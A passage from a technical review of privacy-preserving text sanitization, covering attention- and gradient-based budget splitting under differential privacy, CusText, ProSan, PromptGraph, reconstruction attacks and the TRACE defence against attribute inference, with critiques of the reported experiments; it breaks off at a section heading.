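Σₖ hₖ = (g/σ) Σₖ(zₖ − μ) + Σₖ bₖ = Σₖ bₖ,

because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The offsets are fixed parameters, so the sum is the same at every position and for every text. A constant has a gradient of zero everywhere, and every integrated-gradients score would be zero.

For example, layer normalization turns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22 before it applies gains and offsets. At this stage the results add up to zero, whatever the three starting numbers are. With gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, the sum becomes −1.10 + 0 + 1.35, or about 0.24.

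In the trained model, the gains are not all equal. If ḡ is their average and uₖ is the normalized number (zₖ − μ)/σ, the sum at one position is

Σₖ(gₖ − ḡ)uₖ + Σₖ bₖ.

The target would be constant if all the gains were equal. A high target value means the normalized vectors tend to be large in dimensions with above-average gains. Nothing in BERT's training makes this quantity represent a prediction, a topic or a private fact.

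The later steps hide the problem. The L2 norm makes every token's score positive, even if its 768 attributions sum to zero, and dividing by the total scales up the scores, however small. If the gains were equal, only rounding errors would remain, and the program could still turn them into shares that add up to 8.

The pseudocode could also mean that the program averages over the 768 dimensions and sums over the tokens, instead of the reverse. This reading gives the same rescaled scores, because for a given text it only multiplies the target by a constant, which the rescaling removes.

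### The 180 experiments

Meisenbacher and colleagues combined six ways of splitting the budget with five ways of dividing a text into phrases, on two datasets and at three budgets, giving 180 configurations. They split the budget uniformly or by attention, integrated gradients, KeyBERT, YAKE or information content, which is higher for words that are rarer in a collection of texts. Three of the phrase methods used statistics on which words occur together in web text, one used patterns of parts of speech, and one looked up phrases in the dictionary database WordNet.

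Each dataset had 10,000 reviews. The Trustpilot reviews average 52 words and are labeled with the author's gender, and the Yelp reviews average 187 words and come from ten frequent authors. The researchers set the budgets at 0.1, 1 and 5 times the average length, which gave 5.2, 52 and 260 for Trustpilot and 18.7, 187 and 935 for Yelp. Every review in a dataset got the same total, so shorter reviews had more budget per word and therefore less protection. At a budget of 52, a 26-word review gets an average of 2 per word and a 104-word review gets 0.5.

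Two tests measured privacy. The first used Microsoft's Presidio software to find identifiers in the original texts and counted how many were still completely present after the noise procedure. The second used attribute inference attacks, in which a classifier guessed the author's gender on Trustpilot or identity on Yelp. A static attacker trains the classifier on original texts, while an adaptive attacker first applies the same noise procedure to the training texts, which makes the attack much stronger on Yelp.

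For utility, they trained a sentiment classifier on the noisy texts and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and noisy versions. They also measured perplexity, an indication of how fluent the text is, but left it out of their overall score. That score, called relative gain, is

Uₚ/Uₒ − Pₚ/Pₒ,

where U is the average utility, P is the average success of the privacy tests, and the subscripts stand for private and original texts. If the noise preserves 70% of the utility and 45% of the attackers' success, the relative gain is 0.25. Publishing the original text gives 0.

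The next table shows the Trustpilot results at a budget of 52, averaged over the five phrase methods. F1 scores are in percent. Higher is better for sentiment, similarity and relative gain, and lower is better for the other columns.

| Split | Sentiment F1 | Similarity | Identifiers left | Static attack F1 | Adaptive attack F1 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 84.4 | 0.545 | 6.7% | 49.0 | 57.8 | 0.236 |
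| Attention | 84.2 | 0.542 | 7.5% | 50.0 | 56.8 | 0.231 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.5 | 0.542 | 7.5% | 49.5 | 59.8 | 0.222 |
| Information content | 84.4 | 0.598 | 9.2% | 53.6 | 59.7 | 0.226 |
| KeyBERT | 83.4 | 0.513 | 9.1% | 46.4 | 58.8 | 0.212 |
| YAKE | 94.6 | 0.638 | 15.3% | 57.2 | 62.2 | 0.248 |

On the original texts, the sentiment classifier scored 98.2 and the gender attack 72.1.

Attention and integrated gradients gave almost the same results as the uniform split. Similarity was within 0.003 of the uniform split's, and slightly more identifiers survived. YAKE preserved sentiment far better than the uniform split, but more than twice as many identifiers survived, and both attacks were more successful. Kleinert describes YAKE as having very high utility and low privacy, and recommends using it only with a low ε.

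The near-equality suggests that the attention and gradient scores differ little between content words, or that their differences are mostly unrelated to what these tests measure. Row means could explain it for attention, because they would give an equal split apart from the effect of word pieces. But integrated gradients involves no such choice of axis and gave nearly the same similarity. Both methods add up the scores of word pieces, which may partly explain why their results are similar, though nobody has tested this.

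### Does splitting the budget help?

Meisenbacher and colleagues used an analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test how much of the variation in relative gain came from the splitting method and how much from the phrase method. Both had significant effects (F = 3.97, p = 0.002 for the splitting method; F = 5.57, p < 0.001 for the phrase method). There was no sign that the best split depended on the phrase method (F = 0.63, p = 0.88).

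The splitting method had a significant but small effect. The sums of squares imply that it accounted for about 3.5% of the total variation, compared with 3.9% for the phrase method and 58% for the size of the budget. The significant result also doesn't show that attention is better than a uniform split. Only 25 of the 435 pairs of combinations differed significantly, and in 21 of those, the worse combination used KeyBERT.

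The table shows their relative gains, averaged over both datasets and all three budgets, first for all five phrase methods and then for part-of-speech phrases alone.

| Split | All phrase methods | Part-of-speech phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.208 | 0.224 |
| Attention | 0.204 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Information content | 0.211 | 0.227 |
| KeyBERT | 0.187 | 0.222 |
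| YAKE | 0.219 | 0.232 |

Averaged over all phrase methods, the uniform split did slightly better than attention and integrated gradients, and it equalled or beat attention at every budget on both datasets. Meisenbacher and colleagues nonetheless write that uniform splits rarely give superior results. They highlight attention with part-of-speech phrases, which had the best average of all 30 combinations, at 0.236.

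The attention split's lead of 0.012 over the uniform split with part-of-speech phrases also looks fragile. The two splits' similarity scores, which do not depend on training a classifier, were within 0.007 of each other in all six settings, and the attention split left slightly more identifiers in the text each time. Its lead therefore came from the trained sentiment and attack classifiers, whose results varied considerably between the three training runs.

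On Yelp at a budget of 187, for example, attention gave a mean sentiment F1 of 53.1, with a standard deviation of 8.7 between runs. The uniform split gave 48.1 in every run, which suggests that the classifier always predicted the same class. The attention figures are consistent with two runs that also scored 48.1 and one that scored about 63. If that third run had scored 48.1 too, the relative gain with attention would have been 0.169 instead of 0.195, below the uniform split's 0.182.

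Some of the success of part-of-speech phrases may also come from words that got no noise. At the lowest Trustpilot budget, with the uniform split, 5.8% of identifiers survived with these phrases, compared with 0.8% to 1.4% with the other phrase methods. Adding the budgets of a few words hardly explains this difference, because the average word gets only 0.1. The word2vec models had no embedding for phrases that occurred fewer than five times in the training text, and the published method doesn't cover how to handle them. If they pass through unchanged, rare names would be among the identifiers most likely to survive.

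Meisenbacher and colleagues discuss another weakness of relative gain, which is that it tended to rise as they weakened the protection. On Yelp, the uniform split averaged 0.128 at the smallest budget and 0.289 at the largest. At the largest budget, the adaptive attacker identified the author almost as well as from the original texts (88.8 compared with 94.4). Choosing a method by relative gain alone could therefore produce text that exposes its author.

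The tests also cover little of what makes a word private. Kleinert notes that sensitivity depends on the task and that the attacks covered only authorship and gender. Dividing the budget by attention might hide a word like "tremor" unusually well or badly, and neither attack would necessarily show this.

### When budgets depend on the private text

Even if attention identified the private words, splitting the budget by attention would weaken the formal guarantee. Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) rely on basic composition, the theorem that the budgets of separate steps add up. As they stated it, the theorem applies to fixed budgets, and neither paper covers the case below.

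Differential privacy compares what the tool does with two possible texts. With fixed budgets, the third word gets the same ε in both texts, so if the word itself is the same, its output reveals nothing about which text was the original. With attention or integrated gradients, changing "tremor" to "cough" can change the scores of "Marta" and every other word. Because the program divides each score by the total, a change in one word's score would change the other words' shares even if their scores stayed the same. The amount of noise on "Marta" then contains information about the illness.

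To see how much this can reveal, take a word whose embedding is the single number 0. Laplace noise with budget ε has the density

f(z) = (ε/2) exp(−ε|z|).

Suppose the word gets ε = 1 if the text is about a tremor and ε = 3 if it is about a cough. The ratio of the two densities at z is

(½e^(−|z|)) / (³⁄₂e^(−3|z|)) = ⅓e^(2|z|).

This ratio is 2.5 at z = 1, about 134 at z = 3 and about 7,300 at z = 5. It grows without limit as z increases, so no finite ε bounds it, even though the word is the same in both texts. An observer who sees a noisy value far from 0 can be nearly certain that the smaller budget applied.

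The experiments use 300 dimensions, where the noise has an average length of 300 at ε = 1 (standard deviation 17) and 100 at ε = 3 (standard deviation 6). Anyone who knew the original word and saw its noisy vector could therefore tell the two budgets apart almost every time, even without an extreme noise value.

However, the tool releases only the word nearest to the vector. This removes much of the information, and with a finite vocabulary the ratio is bounded, but it can still be far larger than the guarantee allows. Suppose the texts are "Marta tremor" and "Marta cough", the total budget is 4, and the embeddings lie on a line, with "tremor" and "cough" 1 apart. "Marta" gets a budget of 1 in the first text and 3 in the second, and it turns into the next word on the right if the noise exceeds 5.

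The probability of noise above 5 is ½e^(−5ε), which is 0.0034 for the first text and 0.00000015 for the second, a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under the metric version of differential privacy, with a total budget of 4 and a distance of 1, the ratio can be at most e⁴, or about 55. The tool therefore breaks its stated guarantee, although the outputs that break it are rare in this example.

The composition proof fails here because it multiplies one ratio for each word and uses the same εᵢ in the numerator and denominator. If εᵢ differs between the two texts, the bound for a single word no longer applies, so adding the bounds proves nothing, even if the shares add up to the same total for every text. The same objection applies to the KeyBERT and YAKE splits, and to any method that chooses phrases based on the private text.

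The measured attack results are still valid because they do not depend on the theorem. But the nominal ε of a tool with these splits is not a worst-case privacy guarantee for a patient.

### Ways to repair the guarantee

The simplest fix is to choose the budgets without looking at the text, as a uniform split does if the number of words is public. This means giving up on protecting private words more than other words.

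Another option is to spend part of the budget on computing noisy attention scores, then use only those scores to divide the rest. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studies composition when someone chooses later budgets after seeing earlier outputs. Basic composition allows such choices as long as the running total stays below a limit set in advance. The noisy scores would count as an earlier output, unlike the original scores. A text has many words and each score can depend on all of them, so the noise might have to be large enough to make the scores nearly useless.

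*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2007) addresses a similar problem for databases. Its method adds less noise when the particular database needs less, but the amount of noise can itself reveal something about the data, so the noise level changes only gradually between similar databases. The method also uses noise with heavier tails than Laplace noise to avoid any extra chance of failure in the guarantee.

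Cauchy noise has tails heavy enough to keep the ratio between its densities at two different scales bounded. At scale s, the density is proportional to s/(s² + z²), so the ratio of the density at scale 1 to the density at scale 3 is 3 at z = 0 and falls towards ⅓ as |z| grows. Budgets that depend on attention would need a similar construction, along with a proof that changing one word can't change the scores too much. BERT has no obvious limit of this kind.

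A third approach assigns each vocabulary word a public budget, so that "Kowalczyk" has a lower ε than "terrible" in every sentence. *Providing Input-Discriminative Protection for Local Differential Privacy* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents mechanisms for inputs with different budgets. In one version, the smaller budget of any two inputs limits how well an observer can distinguish them, and the mechanism's output probabilities must meet all these limits together. Looking up a word's budget in a table and adding Laplace noise at that level would fail for the same reason as before. This approach suits scores that depend only on the word, such as corpus frequency, but not attention, which also depends on the context.

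### Stopwords and published scores

Budgets also have no effect on stopwords, because the tool releases them unchanged, as in both the 2025 and 2026 experiments. The NLTK stopword list, which Meisenbacher and colleagues used in 2026, includes "he", "she", "his", "her" and "not". In a medical note, such words can reveal a patient's gender or whether a test result was positive.

In this system, a stopword with a score of zero gets no noise, whereas a content word with a budget close to zero would get almost unlimited noise. If "she" always comes out as "she", and "he" can never come out as "she", no finite ε bounds the difference between them. At best, the document guarantee applies only to pairs of texts with the same stopwords in the same places.

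The adaptive attacker may have done so well on Yelp partly because the function words were all still in the text. Researchers have long used the frequencies of these words to recognize authors. At the smallest budget, with the uniform split, the noise had destroyed so much meaning that the sentiment classifier reached an F1 of only 48.1, but the attacker still identified the author with an F1 of 77.5. Meisenbacher and colleagues did not test the attack without function words, and review length or other habits could also have helped the attacker.

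Publishing the word scores or the budget shares along with the text would reveal more about the original text. BERT is public, so an attacker could compute the scores for "tremor", "cough" and other candidates and see which sentence matches the published figures. In a related leak, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that attackers can use gradient-based explanations to help infer whether a person's record was in a model's training data. A published budget split would instead expose the text that the tool is supposed to protect.

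## Replacing the most important words or the least important

A simpler kind of privacy tool ranks the words of a text by influence, replaces some of them and publishes the rest unchanged, without dividing a budget. Two systems from 2024 replace opposite ends of the ranking. *A Different Level Text Protection Mechanism With Differential Privacy* (Fu, 2024) replaces the words that receive the most attention in BERT, on the assumption that important words are the ones to protect. ProSan, which Shen and colleagues built for prompts to online language models, replaces the words that matter least to the model's answer, because the user can do without them.

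### How CusText replaces a word

Fu's replacement step is CusText, which Chen, Mo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*. CusText divides the vocabulary into sets of K words, with K = 20 in the main experiments. It picks any word that has no set yet, groups it with the 19 closest remaining words, and repeats this until every word has a set. It can replace a word only with a member of that word's own set.

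Each pair of words in a set has a score u(x, y), which is 0 for a word paired with itself and −1 for the most distant pair. CusText turns x into y with probability

e^(ε·u(x, y)/2) / Σ e^(ε·u(x, y′)/2),

where the sum covers all words y′ in the set. Exchanging x for another word in the set changes the top of this fraction by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the bottom by at most the same factor, so the whole probability changes by at most e^ε. The original word is always the likeliest output. At ε = 3 in a set of 20, it comes out unchanged between 5% and 19% of the time, depending on how close the other words are.

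The guarantee covers only words in the same set. The sets are public, so the output word always reveals which set the original word came from, such as a set of symptoms. CusText also leaves words outside its vocabulary unchanged, except for numbers. If its vocabulary of 65,713 words doesn't include "Kowalczyk", the surname stays in the text whatever its score.

### Replacing the words with the most attention

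Fu scores words by the averaged attention weights of a pretrained BERT, leaving out CLS and SEP. CusText then replaces a chosen share of the highest-scoring words. To test the ranking, Fu also replaced the lowest-scoring words and compared the accuracy of BERT sentiment classifiers on SST-2. The table gives the results at ε = 3.

| Share replaced | Top words, training and test data | Bottom words, training and test data | Top words, test data only | Bottom words, test data only |
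|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.881 | 0.887 |
| 20% | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.876 |
| 30% | 0.870 | 0.882 | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| 40% | 0.860 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.840 |
| 50% | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.780 | 0.820 |

Accuracy was 0.905 on untouched text and 0.72 when CusText replaced everything. (The caption in Fu's paper labels these figures QNLI, but 0.905 is the accuracy that Chen and colleagues give for SST-2.)

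Replacing high-attention words lowered accuracy more than replacing low-attention words in every row, and Fu concludes that the method correctly identifies important words. But the differences are small. At 10%, the gap of 0.009 is about 16 of the 1,800 test sentences. Fu reports neither repeated runs nor a comparison with randomly chosen words.

Replacing the top half of the words reduced performance by 0.065, and replacing the bottom half reduced it by 0.040. These losses total 0.105, less than the 0.185 lost when all the words were replaced. Each half apparently contains enough evidence of sentiment to partly compensate for losing the other, so the low-attention words are far from irrelevant.

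Even a large gap would show only that high-attention words matter more to the sentiment task. The dataset has no labels for private words, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether the selected words were private. Fu used GPT-4 to analyse the top words and found that they were often nouns, pronouns and punctuation marks. A pronoun may need protection, but a full stop contains no private information, and each one selected takes a place that could have gone to a name.

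Fu argues that the tool protects privacy as well as CusText does, because it uses the same replacement step. Chen and colleagues had tested CusText by masking each word of the altered text in turn and using BERT to predict the original word. BERT was correct less than 2% of the time at settings where the sentiment classifier still reached an accuracy of about 0.7.

But in that test CusText had altered the surrounding words too. If Fu's tool replaces 10% of a ten-word sentence, the other nine words are unprotected and give BERT a much better context for guessing the tenth. The CusText result therefore does not apply to Fu's tool, and Fu did not measure how well the tool protected the selected words.

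When a word occurs several times, Fu's tool can either draw a new replacement each time or reuse the first one. On QNLI, a question-answering dataset, reuse raised accuracy from 0.801 to 0.843 when the top half of words were replaced. Fu warns that reuse may be easier to attack, but it helps against an attacker who collects many independent replacements of a word and identifies the original as the most frequent output. Chen and colleagues needed only 80 to 110 replacements to do this with 95% confidence for four test words at ε = 3, using the same type of embeddings as Fu. Reuse gives the attacker a single draw, although it also reveals which positions contained the same word.

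### Replacing the words that matter least

ProSan's importance score starts from the prompt q and the model's answer y. A local model, LLaMA-2-7B, computes the gradient of its loss L(q, y) with respect to each token's embedding. ProSan averages the gradient vectors over a word's pieces to get g, takes the norm, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

K = (‖g‖ − min) / (max − min),

where the minimum and maximum are over the words of the prompt.

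One of Shen and colleagues' examples describes David, a 42-year-old man from New York City with chronic chest pain and shortness of breath (dyspnea), whose father, Steve, has coronary artery disease. The prompt asks which of four diseases David might have. "Chest pain", "dyspnea" and "coronary artery disease" score high, while "David", "Steve" and "New York City" score low.

These scores depend on the task, unlike Fu's attention scores, but they explain the local model's answer rather than the online model's. Even a version of LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on such medical questions answered only 57% of them correctly. If the local model answers incorrectly, its gradients may point to the wrong evidence.

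A second score, self-information, stands for privacy. The self-information of a token is

I(tᵢ) = −log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

so a token with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. ProSan adds up the bits of a word's pieces and rescales the totals to get a privacy score O between 0 and 1. The reasoning is that private details are surprising. In 10,000 sentences from a dataset of personal information, named entities had clearly higher self-information than other words. The name of the astronaut Neil Alden Armstrong also scored lower than that of an unknown person in the same position.

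Surprise is an unreliable sign of privacy, though. If the four pieces of "Kowalczyk" have probabilities of 1/1024, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, the surname gets 14 bits of surprise. The model can copy the surname from the context at its second mention, and if each piece then has a probability of 0.9, the total falls to 0.6 bits. Similarly, "cancer" is easy to predict after "the oncologist is treating her for", even though it is the private fact. The test on named entities could not reveal this problem, because a diagnosis usually isn't a named entity.

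The privacy score also has less effect than one might expect. ProSan ranks the words from least to most important and takes the first part of the list, then keeps only nouns, numbers and adjectives from that part. A word's own privacy score plays no role in this selection. Only the prompt's average self-information H does, because it determines the share of words to take:

γ = λ / (1 + e^(−H)),

where λ is a constant. This share hardly changes between ordinary prompts. An average of 3 bits per word gives 0.95λ, and an average of 6 bits gives 1.00λ. Shen and colleagues nevertheless report a better balance than with fixed shares.

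For each selected word, the language model RoBERTa proposes replacements that fit the context. ProSan then chooses among them with probabilities proportional to

e^((K − O)·s),

where s is the similarity between the candidate and the original word, from 0 to 1. If K = 0.1 and O = 0.9, a completely different word is 2.2 times as likely as a synonym. Because K − O always lies between −1 and 1, this ratio can never exceed e, or about 2.7, so even the most private word has a real chance of turning into a close relative.

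### A test that suits the design

Shen and colleagues tested ProSan on medical questions (MedQA), chat summaries (SAMSum) and programming tasks (CodeAlpaca). They compared it with HaS, which replaces named entities and restores them in the answer, and with SanText+, the differentially private method of Yue and colleagues. The table shows the share of private details each method hid and the quality of GPT-3.5's responses, with higher numbers being better for both.

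| Method | Details hidden | Medical accuracy | Summary score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | – | 0.521 | 0.307 | 0.312 |
| ProSan | 96.0% | 0.498 | 0.311 | 0.295 |
| ProSan, small model | 99.8% | 0.476 | 0.291 | 0.312 |
| HaS | 58.3% | 0.201 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| SanText+ | 66.9% | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.162 |

The small model is a version of Flan-T5 trained on pairs of original and altered prompts. It runs on a laptop and computes neither score, yet it hid more details than the system that trained it. It may simply have learned to recognize the kinds of detail used in the test.

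Shen and colleagues inserted those details themselves because the datasets contained no labelled private information, and they chose details that would not affect the answer. They added a name, an occupation, a sexual orientation and an age to the medical questions. The accuracy of their fine-tuned LLaMA model was 0.571 before the insertion and 0.573 after it.

This choice favours ProSan, because a tool that replaces the least influential words will find details selected for having no influence. ProSan hid 95% of the details in the medical questions, but only 51% when it replaced the same share of words at random, so the importance ranking does find them. But the symptoms and diagnoses already in the questions did not count as private. Nor did the names of the people talking in the chats, because a summary needs them, although the inserted name of a transcriber did.

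*PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) later reported much weaker results for ProSan on the same three datasets. ProSan hid about 65% of private items, only slightly more than the 62% that simple pattern matching hid. An attacker could still infer the type or meaning of a sensitive attribute 61% of the time, but could recover its exact value less than 10% of the time. Gu and colleagues also counted private items in the online model's response, which may explain part of the drop from 96%. They were comparing rivals with their own system, which could have biased the results, but the drop is too large to trust the 96% figure outside the original test.

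### Words that are both important and private

The two rules are easiest to compare on a prompt such as "Marta Kowalczyk from Røros has a terrible tremor. Which department should examine her?" Suppose attention and gradients both rank "tremor" and "department" high, and "Kowalczyk" and "terrible" low.

| Word | Important | Private | Replacing the most important | Replacing the least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
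| "tremor" | Yes | Yes | Hidden, but the answer may be wrong | Published |
| "Kowalczyk" | No | Yes | Published | Hidden |
| "department" | Yes | No | Replaced for no benefit | Kept |
| "terrible" | No | No | Kept | Replaced, with little harm |

ProSan's rule is better for prompts because it fails only on "tremor", but that failure follows from its design. If "tremor" has the highest importance in the prompt, the rule puts it last in the list of words to replace, however high its privacy score.

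Under Fu's rule, CusText replaces "tremor" with another word from its set at least 81% of the time at ε = 3. A reader still learns roughly what kind of symptom it is, and the online model may give advice about the wrong symptom.

One of Shen and colleagues' examples is such a case. The prompt describes a 30-year-old farmer named James with a widened aorta, whose genetic test confirms Marfan syndrome, and asks for the best medication. ProSan replaced him with a 70-year-old patient named Robert but sent "Marfan Syndrome" unchanged, although the paper lists health information among the private details that need protection. HaS changed the disease to "Elmo's Syndrome", which made the question useless.

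One defence of ProSan is that a diagnosis exposes no one once the name is removed. This defence may hold when a doctor asks about one of many patients, but it is weaker when James asks about himself, because the provider usually knows whose account sent the prompt.

How often a sensitive detail is also needed for a useful response depends on the model that answers. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searched for the version of each prompt that disclosed the least while still getting a useful response. With GPT-5, it could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details and generalize another 8.6%, while 5.7% had to stay unchanged. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 69.7% had to stay unchanged.

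These figures support ProSan's assumption that users can do without most of the private details in their prompts. They also suggest that a small local model may be bad at identifying which details users can leave out, because it can depend on details that a stronger online model doesn't need.

PromptGraph shows the conflict within a single system. It gives each phrase a privacy score and each pair of related phrases a weight, based on how much harder it becomes to predict one phrase when the other is masked. It then looks for the set of phrases to hide that maximizes

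(sum of their privacy scores) − λ · (sum of the weights of all pairs they belong to).

Suppose "tremor" has a privacy score of 0.8 and belongs to three pairs, each with a weight of 1. At λ = 0.2, hiding it gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the system hides it. Raising λ to 0.3 changes the gain to 0.8 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, so the system publishes it.

When Gu and colleagues removed the pair weights, the success rate of attribute inference fell from 35% to 24%, and the score for chat summaries fell from 0.149 to 0.057. When they removed the part of the privacy score that depends on context, both rose, to 56% and 0.197. Many of the phrases that revealed attributes were evidently also useful for the summary. Scoring pairs makes the trade-off between privacy and usefulness explicit, but someone still has to set λ.

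### Keeping, removing or replacing

Fu's tool and ProSan both replace a word with another plausible word, which can be the worst option when the word is a diagnosis. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, studied 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each. They removed or replaced one statement at a time, sent the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used a separate model to score the response's quality.

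When the user wanted a concrete task done, removing a health statement raised the score by 0.19 points. Replacing it with a false one lowered the score by about 13.9, because the model treated the invented condition as fact. In personal conversations, removal lowered the score by 5.78 points. Replacement lowered it less, by about 4.1, because a made-up illness kept the response sympathetic. The value of a health detail can therefore depend on the prompt.

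The exact figures are uncertain because the 1,920 statements were divided among 42 combinations of task and privacy type, an average of about 46 each, and a model did the scoring. But the difference between removing and replacing health details in concrete tasks is large, and neither an attention weight nor a gradient norm indicates which is better.

Liu and colleagues also removed statements in pairs and found that some made each other redundant. If someone calls herself a student and also mentions studying, removing either statement alone protects little because the other reveals the same fact. A tool that ranks words one by one can easily miss this redundancy.

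A small local model trained for the task chooses whether to keep, remove or replace each statement, depending on what the user wants. It also puts the withheld details back into the response. Even in the mode that favours privacy, 40.5% of the sensitive statements remained in the prompts.

*BodhiPromptShield* (2026) adds two options. A tool can replace a term with a labelled placeholder, such as "person 1", and restore the original locally afterwards. It can also use a more general description, such as "a connective-tissue disorder" for Marfan syndrome. A placeholder avoids the false premise that a made-up name or disease would introduce, but a model can't recommend a drug for "disease 1". A general description may preserve enough meaning for an answer, but the paper found that it did not control the exposure of identifiers.

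### Recovering the replaced words

Replacing the right words is of little use if an attacker can work out the originals. The mask test that Fu relies on is a weak attack, because it covers up the replacement and guesses from the context alone. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, showed that an attacker should also use the replacement itself. Given an output y, the best guess without context is the word x with the highest value of

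Pr(y | x) · Pr(x).

The first factor comes from the public replacement procedure and the second from how common each word is in similar texts. Suppose the output is "quiver". CusText leaves "quiver" unchanged with probability 0.20 and turns "tremor" into "quiver" with probability 0.05, but "tremor" is ten times as common as "quiver" in medical notes. The odds that the original word was "tremor" rather than "quiver" are then 0.05 × 10 to 0.20 × 1, or 2.5 to 1.

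To take context into account, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge which of the ten most likely originals for each word fitted the altered sentence. The attacker needed only 1,000 unaltered sentences of a similar kind. On SST-2 at ε = 4, this attack recovered 50.3% of the words processed by CusText+, a version of CusText that leaves stopwords unchanged. Reading the output alone would reveal at most 28% of them, because at this ε CusText leaves a word in a set of 20 unchanged with at most that probability.

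Nobody has run this attack on Fu's tool. At ε = 3 each replacement is noisier, but the attacker would have most of the original sentence as context. The average success rate may also overstate the risk to rare surnames, because the attack favours common words.

In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) object that Tong and colleagues used a fixed ε per word, which gave longer texts larger total budgets. Meisenbacher's team gave every document in a dataset the same total budget and had large language models reconstruct the texts, with three pairs of altered and original texts as examples. The table shows results for Yelp reviews altered by SanText+ with an average ε of 1 per word. The last two columns show how often static and adaptive attackers identified a review's author.

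| Text | Similarity to the original | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanText+ output | 0.421 | 43.2% | 82.9% |
| Reconstructed by GPT-4o mini | 0.615 | 32.8% | 68.6% |
| Reconstructed by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.586 | 57.6% | 79.2% |

Both models recovered much of the meaning. GPT-4o mini also made the author harder to identify, probably because it replaced traces of the author's style with its own. Hiding the author but recovering the meaning would be a bad result for a medical note, since the diagnosis is part of the meaning. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that people often overestimate how well sanitization works, because the remaining context lets attackers infer what a tool removed.

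The mechanism sometimes returns the original word, which leaves nothing to recover. Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, reimplemented the mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues. In most of the experiments they repeated, an exact search for the word nearest to the noisy embedding returned the original word 99% of the time. They suspect that Feyisetan and colleagues got their 2019 results with an approximate search that their paper did not mention.

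Exact search so often returns the original word because the noise rarely points closely enough towards a neighbour. If the noise has length r, a neighbour at distance d from the original word is closer to the noisy point only if the cosine of the angle between the noise and the direction of the neighbour exceeds d/(2r). In 300 dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, and this cosine has a standard deviation of only 0.058. With r = 10 and d = 4, the cosine must exceed 0.2, which happens roughly once in 4,000 draws for any one neighbour.

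Carpentier and colleagues therefore used a corrected version of the mechanism, which chooses at random among the nearest words. At ε = 100, it changed the name "Emily Carter" in a sample text but left the street address intact, and the e-mail address still contained "carter". At ε = 35, it made the same text unreadable.

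## Scoring the words that give a private fact away

Fu's tool scores words by BERT's general attention, and ProSan scores them by their effect on a model's answer, so neither measures how much a word reveals a private fact. A developer can instead have a model predict something private about the author, such as age or home town, and score each word by its effect on that prediction. Influence is then a much better proxy for privacy sensitivity, because a word that makes the correct prediction more likely helps at least that model infer a private fact.

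Suppose a model has to guess three things about the patient in "Marta Kowalczyk from Røros has a terrible tremor". "Marta" should matter most to the guess about her gender, "Røros" to the guess about where she lives, and "tremor" to the guess about her health. "Terrible", which had the most influence on the sentiment classifier, should matter little to any of these guesses.

Attribute inference also works on texts that contain no names or places. *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment by someone who walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The phrase refers to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, so a well-informed reader can work out where the commenter lived. A program that searches for place names would not flag the phrase.

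### How TRACE uses attention

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, used attention to find such clues. Their tool, TRACE, works as follows:

1. Add a question about one attribute, such as income, to the author's text.
2. Run Llama-2-7B-Chat on the result and take the last layer's attention from the final token to each token of the text.
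3. Add up the attention to the pieces of each word.
4. List the ten words with the highest totals (30 on a second dataset).
5. Have GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o guess the attribute and explain the guess step by step, with quotations from the text.
6. Give the text, the guess, the explanation and the word list to the same GPT model, and tell it to generalize the revealing parts and leave the rest alone.

TRACE repeats this for up to five rounds. It stops early if the text no longer changes or the model's confidence in its guess falls below a threshold.

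The attention scores are less closely tied to the guess than they seem. In a decoder, the last layer's attention at a given position affects only the prediction of the next token. The paper's attack prompt requires the model to begin its response with the fixed label "Type" and write out its reasoning before it guesses. If the question in the first step uses the same format, the attention scores reflect how the model produces that label. This is another reason to doubt last-layer attention as a measure of influence, although relevant words may still receive more attention at that point.

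Yan and colleagues tested how much the word list and the explanation each contribute to TRACE. GPT-3.5 rewrote 525 synthetic online comments and also carried out the attack. Utility is a language model's rating of how readable the new text is and how faithful it is to the original. Without the word list and the explanation, TRACE is the same as the earlier method of Staab and colleagues.

| The rewriting model receives | Attack accuracy | Correct answer in top three guesses | Utility |
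|---|---|---|---|
| Word list and explanation | 26.86% | 56.38% | 80.83 |
| Explanation only | 31.43% | 58.86% | 86.83 |
| Word list only | 31.62% | 59.05% | – |
| Neither | 37.14% | 64.38% | 91.66 |

The attack succeeded on 67.62% of the original texts. Adding the word list to the explanation lowered the attack's accuracy by 4.57 percentage points, or 24 of the 525 texts, and lowered utility by 6 points. Adding the explanation alone lowered accuracy more, by 5.71 points, and utility less, by 4.83 points.

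### Finding clues or changing more text

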